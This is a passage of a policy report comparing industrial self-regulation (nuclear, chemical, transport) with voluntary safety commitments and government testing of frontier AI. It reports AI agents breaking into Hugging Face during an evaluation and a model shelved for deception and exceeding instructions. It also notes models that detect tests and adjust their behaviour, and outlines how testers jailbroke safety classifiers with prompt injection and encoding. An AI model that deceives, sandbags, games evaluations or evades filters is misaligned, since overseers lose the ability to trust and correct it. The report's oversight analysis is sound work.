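The US chemical industry also organised itself after a disaster. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and surveys showed that the public blamed the industry as a whole. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. A company had to reduce its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the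 association a report signed by its chief executive. No third party had to verify the report, and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used emissions reports that US law requires from manufacturers, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each one was above or below that level. They averaged these differences across each firm's facilities to give the firm a score they could track from year to year.

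The firms that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in their sectors. They also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care made its members improve faster, though the evidence does not establish that it made them worse.

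Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest the programme might have helped by drawing outside attention to the firms that had not joined. Members' emissions did fall, so anyone looking only at them could have called the programme a success.

King and Lenox attribute the poor result to the lack of sanctions and outside checks. Membership made good and bad firms look alike to outsiders, so a dirty firm could gain respectability without cleaning up. Promises between rival AI laboratories have the same weakness. By 2000 Responsible Care was moving towards third-party verification. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King looks back on the research, reports that a federal government report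 credited the study with a direct role in improving the programme.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied whether US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their commitments to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep a commitment if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

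Toffel and Short's companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators responded by scrutinising them less. But only facilities with clean records improved. A regulator that relaxes its scrutiny of everyone who signs a pledge therefore rewards some firms that have not changed, and gives up the surveillance that makes pledges more reliable.

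### Transport: advice after accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates major transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It cannot make rules, but it has strong legal powers to obtain evidence. After an aviation accident, its investigators can go to the site, examine flight logs and maintenance records, and interview relevant staff (*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, 2025). A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, can then turn the findings into binding rules for airlines.

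The NTSB reports that it issued more than 14,900 recommendations between 1967 and 2019, and that recipients acted favourably on over 80% of them on average. The rate stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% every year from 1988 to 2008, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009).

These are impressive figures for a body that cannot compel anyone, but they don't show how quickly anything changed or how much a recommendation would cost to adopt. The board's campaign for automatic train control shows how slow change can be. This technology, now called positive train control, stops or slows a train when its driver makes a mistake. In 1969 two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. The NTSB (2019) calls this the first accident it investigated that such technology would have prevented. According to Progressive Railroading,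 the board recommended automatic train control in 1970, put it on its list of "most wanted" improvements twenty years later, and held a symposium in 2005 to revive discussion of it.

Congress made positive train control mandatory in 2008, after a deadly collision between a commuter train and a freight train in Chatsworth, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had first recommended the technology 38 years earlier. In the NTSB's *Most Wanted Transportation Safety Improvements*, as archived that September, the board still rated the rail regulator's response as "acceptable", though "progressing slowly", so a regulator can receive an acceptable rating while a danger remains for decades.

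Cost is one likely reason for the delay. Railway Age (2020) puts it at roughly $15 billion, for a system that covers 57% of US track and brings little business benefit. The legal mandate was also slow. In 2019 ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, reported that the recommendation was still largely unadopted and blamed this mostly on interference by Congress. Railroads met the deadline of 31 December 2020. The NTSB (2021) reports that by then it had investigated 154 accidents that the technology could have prevented.

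The recommendation probably still mattered. When the Chatsworth crash made lawmakers willing to act, the board had decades of investigations showing what the technology needed to do. The 2008 law specified what systems had to do, such as prevent collisions between trains, and left the choice of technology open. AI laws could use the same approach to avoid some of the outdated thresholds that Ball warns about.

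### Conditions for success, and whether frontier AI meets them

The cases suggest five conditions that help a body without powers to change behaviour. Three cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, and the NTSB has got most of its recommendations adopted without meeting all five conditions.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | 26 utilities in 2010 | 130 to 160 firms in the study | No membership |
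| Shared reputation | Yes, after Three Mile Island | Yes, after Bhopal | Yes, among airlines |
| Access to evidence | Regular inspections | Companies assess themselves | Guaranteed by law |
| Insurer or buyer that acts on ratings | Mutual insurer | None built into the programme | None built into the process |
| Regulator in the background | Can close a plant | Environmental regulators, but no outside check on the codes | Can turn advice into rules |

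Frontier AI seems to meet the first condition easily, since only six companies signed the White House accord. But INPO had every nuclear utility in the country as a member, while Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the accord and foreign developers are also outside it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named models from eight companies as examples of the frontier in March 2025, and three of those companies were Chinese. Even INPO may find it hard to keep everyone in. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining.

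A small membership helps less when the members are fierce competitors. King and Lenox, comparing INPO with Responsible Care, note that regulation had reduced economic competition between nuclear utilities. A utility that stopped a reactor for repairs lost revenue, but had less reason to fear that a rival would take its customers. In the terms of the two-laboratory example, it had little temptation to be the only Fast one. By contrast, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes frontier AI developers as in an "existential race" for market share.

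Competition between AI companies also makes INPO's inspection method hard to copy. Up to two-thirds of an INPO team came from the industry, and the inspectors could share what they learned with every plant after removing the site's name. An AI company would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine its training methods. The oil spill commission heard a similar objection about offshore drilling, where companies feared disclosing proprietary information and wanted assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. An AI inspectorate would therefore need more permanent staff, paid salaries that compete with the developers'.

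It would also have to inspect more often. Nuclear plants use a small number of known designs, so an inspector who returns after two years finds much the same reactor. Frontier AI companies update their models so often that a grade from a six-week inspection could soon describe a model customers no longer use, unless the inspectors also examined the company's safety practices.

It is harder to judge whether AI developers share a reputation. Three Mile Island kept the US nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, so every utility had reason to care about the worst-run plant. Trout argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would similarly damage the whole AI industry. Six companies signed the accord after failures that mainly involved OpenAI's models, which fits this argument. But customers can easily tell AI companies apart, and one company's accident might bring its rivals more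 business. The chemical industry also shows that a shared reputation may encourage companies to improve their image together without improving their conduct. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members by influencing what the public thinks of them.

Frontier AI differs from transport most in access to evidence. A train crash is visible, and the law entitles the NTSB to investigate it. An AI system that evades its developer's controls may leave traces only in the company's internal logs, and CAISI tests models only with the developer's consent. An AI investigator with the NTSB's powers would therefore also need companies to report incidents, or it might never learn of them. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicise them. Under the White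 House accord, each company hires its own auditor, so the operator and the investigator are not fully separate.

Outsiders need evidence to judge a voluntary scheme as well as the companies in it. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care had failed to speed up its members' improvement only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. They write that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Developers of frontier AI publish no comparable series of figures, so a voluntary programme could fail for years without anyone being able to prove it. Drawing lessons from consumer products and energy, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments use industry's expertise but also establish strong ways to verify its safety claims independently.

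No insurer does for AI what Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited does for INPO. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks that a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, could make a few major developers more careful about catastrophic risks. He does not expect one to form by itself and proposes that the law require suitable cover. The nuclear insurer pays for losses at the plant, such as decontamination and lost power, so a utility and its insurer both want to avoid an accident that would ruin the site. But an AI model could help someone attack a hospital without damaging the developer's property. An insurer would have a similar interest in preventing such an attack only if it covered the developer's liability to the victims and courts were likely to hold the developer liable.

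Of these conditions, frontier AI in the United States most clearly lacks a background regulator. INPO could tell the NRC about a dangerous plant, and the NRC could close it. Trump's June order gives no agency comparable licensing power over AI models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds researchers optimistic that domestic AI safety regulation can build on proven nuclear frameworks, but many of the measures it reviews are binding, including requirements to show that risks are below a set threshold and to carry insurance.

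Congress had left a gap in the powers to supervise global investment banks, so in 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission set up a voluntary programme to cover it. The banks assessed their own risks. According to the oil spill commission, firms such as Bear Stearns failed to assess the danger of a housing crash, and in 2008 the agency's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

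Short and Toffel's results suggest that close surveillance makes companies' voluntary commitments more reliable, and that explicit threats at the moment of signing may make them less reliable. For AI, this would favour giving an agency a legal right to inspect developers regularly, even if it rarely used any power to punish them. Companies with a record of breaking their promises would need firmer treatment, because self-regulation worked least well for such companies in both of the air pollution studies.

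## Drawing up voluntary commitments and checking whether they are kept

Under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, each company chose how much to improve, so nobody could show that a company had broken its promise. Many voluntary commitments on AI have the same weakness. An outsider can check a commitment only if it states who will act, what observable action they will take, by what date, what result counts as too dangerous, who will check, and what happens if the company breaks the commitment.

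Any amount of spending fulfills a promise to "invest in security", and without a deadline no one can show that a company is late. A company that sets its danger threshold after seeing its test results can choose one that its model stays below. Checkers need enough access to catch false statements. Consequences for failure are probably the hardest part to get a company to accept voluntarily, because nobody can fine it for breaking a voluntary commitment. But it can agree in advance to delay a release, withdraw a model or publish an explanation.

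The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) includes a promise of "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", carried out partly by independent experts. The table restates this promise in terms an outsider could check. The numbers are illustrative, and specialists would have to set the real ones.

| | Text of July 2023 | Checkable version |
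|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "The companies" | A named executive at each company |
| Observable act | Security testing | Gives a named outside evaluator full access to the final model |
| Date | Before release | At least 30 days before anyone outside the company can use the model |
| Threshold | None | No release while the evaluator can obtain forbidden help with a biological weapon in more than 1 of 100 attempts |
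| Who checks | Independent experts do part of the testing | On release day, the evaluator publishes the test dates, the model version and whether it passed |
| If the company fails | Nothing stated | The company withdraws the model within 48 hours, and its board publishes an explanation |

Under the original wording, an afternoon's work by one consultant could count as external testing. The new version would rule that out, but a company could get around it by training its model to refuse the evaluator's 100 requests and little else, so the evaluator would have to keep some of them secret. A promise about releases also doesn't cover dangers that arise before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation at the time. More precise wording may also discourage companies from signing. Sixteen companies signed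 the 2023 text within a year, perhaps partly because so little of what it asked for could be measured.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. One of the eight commitments concerns the security of model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model. Others include marking AI-generated content and using AI against cancer and climate change. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

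*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check so far. It notes that the July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, so it did not apply to a company that only caught up with the leader. The September version instead covered models more powerful overall than the company's own best.

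Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in documents that the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the full team of four settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments.

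The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing by simulated attack (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
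| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for the commitment on model weights because it treats the software company Palantir inconsistently. If Palantir met none of the three indicators, the average is 17% and eleven companies scored zero. If it met all three, the average is 23% and ten scored zero. Either way, it is the commitment with the lowest score.

The highest score, for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that generate either, and most of these received full credit anyway. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

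Companies did well on commitments that also help sell their products. For example, all sixteen described what their models can do. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models. They were also the only two whose testing covered every risk the White House had listed.

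A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. Wang and colleagues think most companies could reveal more without harm, since at least one company had met every security indicator in public. The method can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

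Companies' own accounts of their compliance are not a safe substitute for independent checks. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders to find security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing material about its models as sharing information, although public reporting was already a separate commitment. Anthropic gave outsiders a more useful account, a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about them.

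### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The promise that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was easier to check because it named the companies, set a deadline and involved a document that anyone could look for. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025.

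The rest of the text was weaker. Each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from governments "as appropriate". In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Nobody had the job of checking the thresholds, and the text attached no consequence to missing the deadline.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped to develop the idea of such frameworks. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two were Nvidia and Magic, a start-up. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute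 and Zhipu. The remaining two signatories were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Some of the published frameworks left out elements that the Seoul text asked for. METR found that nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Cohere's had none of these and concentrated on harms such as malware and discriminatory output. All twelve provided for their own revision.

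Even the frameworks with thresholds set them at different levels. In the versions that METR compared, five companies' frameworks called for stronger safeguards at these levels of help with biological or chemical weapons.

| Framework | Whom the model would have to help | To do what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
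| Anthropic ("CBRN-3") | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it |
| Google DeepMind (level 1) | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft ("High") | Moderately skilled people, or experts | Develop and deliver a known threat, or a novel one in the case of experts |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | Develop a biological weapon |

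A model that helped a novice to make a toxin but not to spread it could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. An evaluator that ran the same tests on both companies' models would therefore have to report against two definitions or persuade the companies to adopt one. Most of the definitions also depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", so two careful testers could disagree about the same results. xAI and Magic relied more on benchmark scores, which are easier to check but may be a poor measure of real danger.

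The frameworks also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI's measures how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. Those baselines stay fixed when a rival releases a stronger model. Meta's threshold depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a literal reading, a dangerous model might stay below that threshold because another company's model already offered the same help.

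### Promises revised under competition

In April 2025, OpenAI stated explicitly that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this statement. OpenAI had also said that it would first confirm that the risk had really changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

The clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements when a rival lacks comparable safeguards. Such a conditional policy can keep two rivals careful over repeated rounds, because a company that cuts corners knows that OpenAI may follow, though it also looks like permission to join a race to the bottom. The main problem is that OpenAI alone decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it may gain from deciding that they are not. Other developers would have more reason to trust the clause if an outside evaluator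 had to confirm that the rival's safeguards fell short and if OpenAI had to restore its requirements once the rival improved.

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR counted version 2.2 among the frameworks with conditions for halting both development and deployment. In version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections could set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

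This is the position of the lone Careful laboratory in the two-laboratory example. The argument is stronger if the rivals are close behind and will not stop, because a pause would then barely delay the danger. However, Anthropic could have foreseen strong competition in 2023, when it first published the policy. If the developers are in an assurance game, giving up the promise also does harm, because rivals now have less reason to expect Anthropic to stop when its own tests give a bad result.

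The decision became one of the main charges in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised and published on 18 November 2026. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its pledges, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center also alleges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, groups that seldom agree.

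The charge about the pledges is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the policy. The statement's broader verdict depends on how one judges Anthropic's argument about pausing on its own. The signatures do not settle whether that argument is right, and some signatories run other AI companies. It is also unclear whether the criticism hurt Anthropic much. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter, report that the company raised more than $81 billion in its share offering the next day. One day is too short to test whether investors care about broken promises, but anyone designing voluntary commitments should not assume that they do.

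The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. A stricter agreement could require 60 days' notice before a company's weaker approach takes effect, and keep the old one in force for any model already in training. An evaluator could publish a comparison of the old and new approaches during the notice period.

Changes that strengthen a framework should not have to wait. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered the original, which dates largely from December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

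A framework can also weaken without any change to its text if the people who apply it leave. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI says the team still exists. Such a dispute would be easier to settle if the commitment named the responsible executive and required the company to report changes in the team's staff and authority.

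### A company that held back a model

OpenAI also provides the best-known case of restraint. In August 2026 it slowed work on a model called Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities in OpenAI's framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

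On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to reach this level, and the framework required stronger safeguards. OpenAI released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra. The threshold thus affected the timing and conditions of the release but did not prevent it.

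On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. No regulator had ordered it to do so. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked without checking back.

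But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. A model that deceives customers and exceeds its instructions would be hard for them to use, so withholding it was partly ordinary quality control. The delay probably also did OpenAI little harm. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, only the week before. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

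Political pressure may also have contributed. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came a day before the meeting between AI executives and President Trump at which OpenAI signed the White House accord. Little more than a week before the August slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies that the Senate might act if they did not slow down, according to TechSpot. A company that slows down without being legally required to may still be trying to avoid a law. It is hard to know what OpenAI would have done if it had had no other new model to sell and a rival had been clearly ahead.

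The August case is more informative than the September one for anyone checking promises. OpenAI had published the cyber threshold beforehand, so outsiders knew what was supposed to happen when a model reached it, although OpenAI itself judged whether Astra had done so. With GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain's public explanation described bad behaviour but gave no measured limit that the model had exceeded. The Wall Street Journal also reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it. If the company had released the model instead, outsiders could not easily have shown that it had broken a promise.

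On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training. This would catch dangers earlier than a promise about releases. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the idea, and it described a full safety case, a complete evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as a goal.

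### What a promise adds

A company that keeps a promise may only be doing what it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues measured what companies did but could not tell whether the commitments had changed it. King and Lenox could at least compare members of Responsible Care with non-members. A similar comparison is difficult for frontier AI because most of the leading American developers signed the same commitments.

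Comparing early with late signatories does not solve the problem. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. Individual scores support this view. Six of the seven July signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and each scored at least 67%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. The type of company seems to have mattered more than signing early. The forum may also have helped, since it publishes technical guidance on keeping such commitments.

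The dates of the Seoul frameworks are better evidence. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. METR counted twelve in March 2025, the month after the deadline, and still twelve in December. We would expect a rush before the deadline and nothing after it if the promise had made some companies act. The summit did not prompt all twelve, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks in 2023, and some companies may also have been preparing for European rules. A published framework also shows only that a company has written down what it intends to do.

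Observers learn more about a company's conduct when keeping a promise is expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring after the Hugging Face incident adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. A company is unlikely to accept that for appearances alone, but it might to avoid another costly accident. The strongest evidence would be internal records from before and after a bad test result, showing the planned release date, who proposed a delay, which clause they cited and how much the delay was expected to cost. Such records would help establish whether staff had wanted to release the model and changed their minds because of the framework. Outsiders rarely see them, so a body that oversees commitments should ask for access when the companies sign.

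It should also ask each company at that point to describe what it already does and what the law already requires of it. OpenAI partly did the second in May 2026, when it published a separate document on how its practices meet legal requirements in California and Europe. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as also covering internal practices that go beyond the law. With this baseline, a report six months later could show which practices were new.

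A public register could then list every promise with its deadline and evidence, and mark it as kept, broken or unknown. The "unknown" category would avoid treating a company's silence as proof of failure. If a company's entries stayed unknown for years, customers and officials would at least know what to ask it about.

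## Testing models through government institutes that cannot compel access

An evaluation institute could fill in some of the entries that such a register would mark "unknown", because it can test a model itself instead of relying on what the company has published. But neither the UK AI Security Institute nor CAISI can compel a company to provide a model. Each learns only as much as the company allows, and the company can stop cooperating at almost any stage.

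### A pre-deployment test, step by step

A test begins with an agreement about who may see the model, where and for how long, and what the testers may disclose. The American institute, CAISI, announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, the agreements cover tests before and after release, some of them in classified facilities. If a company refuses to sign, the institute has to wait until the model is released and test the version any customer can buy.

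The agreement also settles the type of access, which largely determines what the testers can find.

| Type of access | What the institute can learn | What it loses if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the finished product responds, with its safeguards on | Any chance to test before release |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | Refusals may hide abilities that an attacker could later unlock |
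| Internal reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer | How it succeeded or failed, and whether it seemed to recognise a test | A deliberate failure may look like a lack of ability |
| Weights | How it behaves after further training, on computers the company cannot watch | The testers depend on the company's servers, where it may see their questions |

According to NIST, developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, but "removed" may not mean that every safeguard is gone. A company may use filters to block dangerous requests, and it trains the model to refuse them. When CAISI measured the abilities of three leading American models for a report in July 2026, the developers' filters were off but the trained refusals were still active. Someone who stole the weights could remove both, so the tests may understate what the models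 could do if stolen.

The testers then choose which threats to look for. They can do this alone, but they choose better if the company shares its own early results and explains what it trained the model to do. Otherwise they may spend most of their time on hacking and miss that the model has become unusually good at virology.

Evaluations also need a baseline, because a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The most direct comparison is between people who have the model and people who don't, and the difference in their performance is called uplift. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices can plan a difficult laboratory procedure with only the internet, and 25 out of another 100 can do it with the model's help. The uplift is 15 percentage points, although with groups of this size the true figure could plausibly be from about 5 to 25. Such studies are slow and expensive, and their methods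 are still unsettled. CAISI published draft guidance on them only in November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

A cheaper baseline is an older model's score on the same tasks. The institute needs both models in the same condition for this comparison. If the company removes the filters from the new model but not the older one, part of any apparent jump in ability may come from the missing filters.

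Most of the work goes into elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Testers try different instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and let it work for longer. Small choices can affect the results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores on three mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a short prompt recommended by the model's developer, although the prompt only specified the format of the answer. CAISI also notes that it tends to report lower scores on a well-known programming test than other evaluators do, probably because of differences in instructions, tools and the amount of text it lets a model generate. An institute therefore needs time, computing power and the developer's best settings, and a company that withholds any of these makes its model look weaker, and so safer, than it is.

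After testing, the institute reports to the company and usually to other parts of the government. It needs the company's consent to publish anything covered by a confidentiality clause. Without that consent, rivals and customers learn nothing, so the test cannot give them the reassurance that the assurance game requires.

The developer then decides how to respond. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" but does not name any. Anthropic described some in September 2025. It had let both institutes test early versions of its classifiers, filters that watch for dangerous requests and answers, before deploying them. The testers got past some of them with prompt injection (instructions slipped into the text that an AI system reads), and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also encoded the conversation so that the filters did not recognise it, which gave them a universal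 jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks many kinds of forbidden answer. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard because a patch would have stopped only that technique. These details come from Anthropic's own account.

To confirm that a repair works, the institute needs the corrected version and enough time to attack it again. If the company refuses, the institute can only repeat its warning. Repairs can also come after people have started using a product, as happened with ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. In the same month, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in it and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

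The company also decides whether and when to release the model. In 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their results on 19 November. This shows that a bad result on one part of a test need not delay a release, though the release was not necessarily reckless, because weak safeguards matter less in a model with modest abilities. An institute should at least ask for the final version of the model and its planned release date. Companies often keep training a model until shortly before release, so test results for an earlier version may not apply to the one that customers receive.

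### What a clean result shows

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a certain dangerous ability before any testing. A test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the ability, and the test misses 20 of them. Of the other 900, 855 pass. So 875 models pass in total, and 20 of them, or 2.3%, have the ability.

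If p is the chance before the test, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that the ability is present despite a clean result is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If the test detects only 40% of the 100 dangerous models, it misses 60, and a model with a clean result still has a 6.6% chance of being dangerous. That is only about a third lower than before the test.

| Chance before the test | Detection rate | Chance after a clean result | Chance after an alarm |
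|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 10% | 40% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 50% | 80% | 17.4% | 94% |
| 50% | 40% | 38.7% | 89% |

The lower rows apply to a model that testers have good reason to worry about, perhaps because its predecessor came close to a threshold. Even after a clean result from the better test, the chance that the model has the dangerous capability is more than one in six. Few people would accept that risk if the capability were helping someone make a biological weapon. As models improve, the chance before testing rises, so the same clean result becomes less reassuring.

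An alarm is not proof either, because with a 10% chance beforehand and the better test, about a third of alarms are false. A company that disputes a finding will sometimes be right, so the institute needs time to repeat the test before anyone acts on the finding.

Nobody knows the precise detection rate of a real test. Testers could estimate it by practising on models whose makers have hidden an ability and counting how often they find it. Poor access and rushed elicitation both reduce the rate. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. An institute that reports finding no dangerous capability should therefore say how long it had, what access it got and which abilities it looked for, so that readers can judge how likely the test was to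 have missed one.

### The British and American institutes

The two institutes started with nearly identical names and purposes, and both later replaced the word "safety". Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which would serve as industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025). NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, or CAISSI. President Trump prefers the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so the new name does not mean that the centre now works only on superhuman systems.

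| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Study serious risks from AI, test models and advise the government | Help industry with testing and standards, and assess national security risks |
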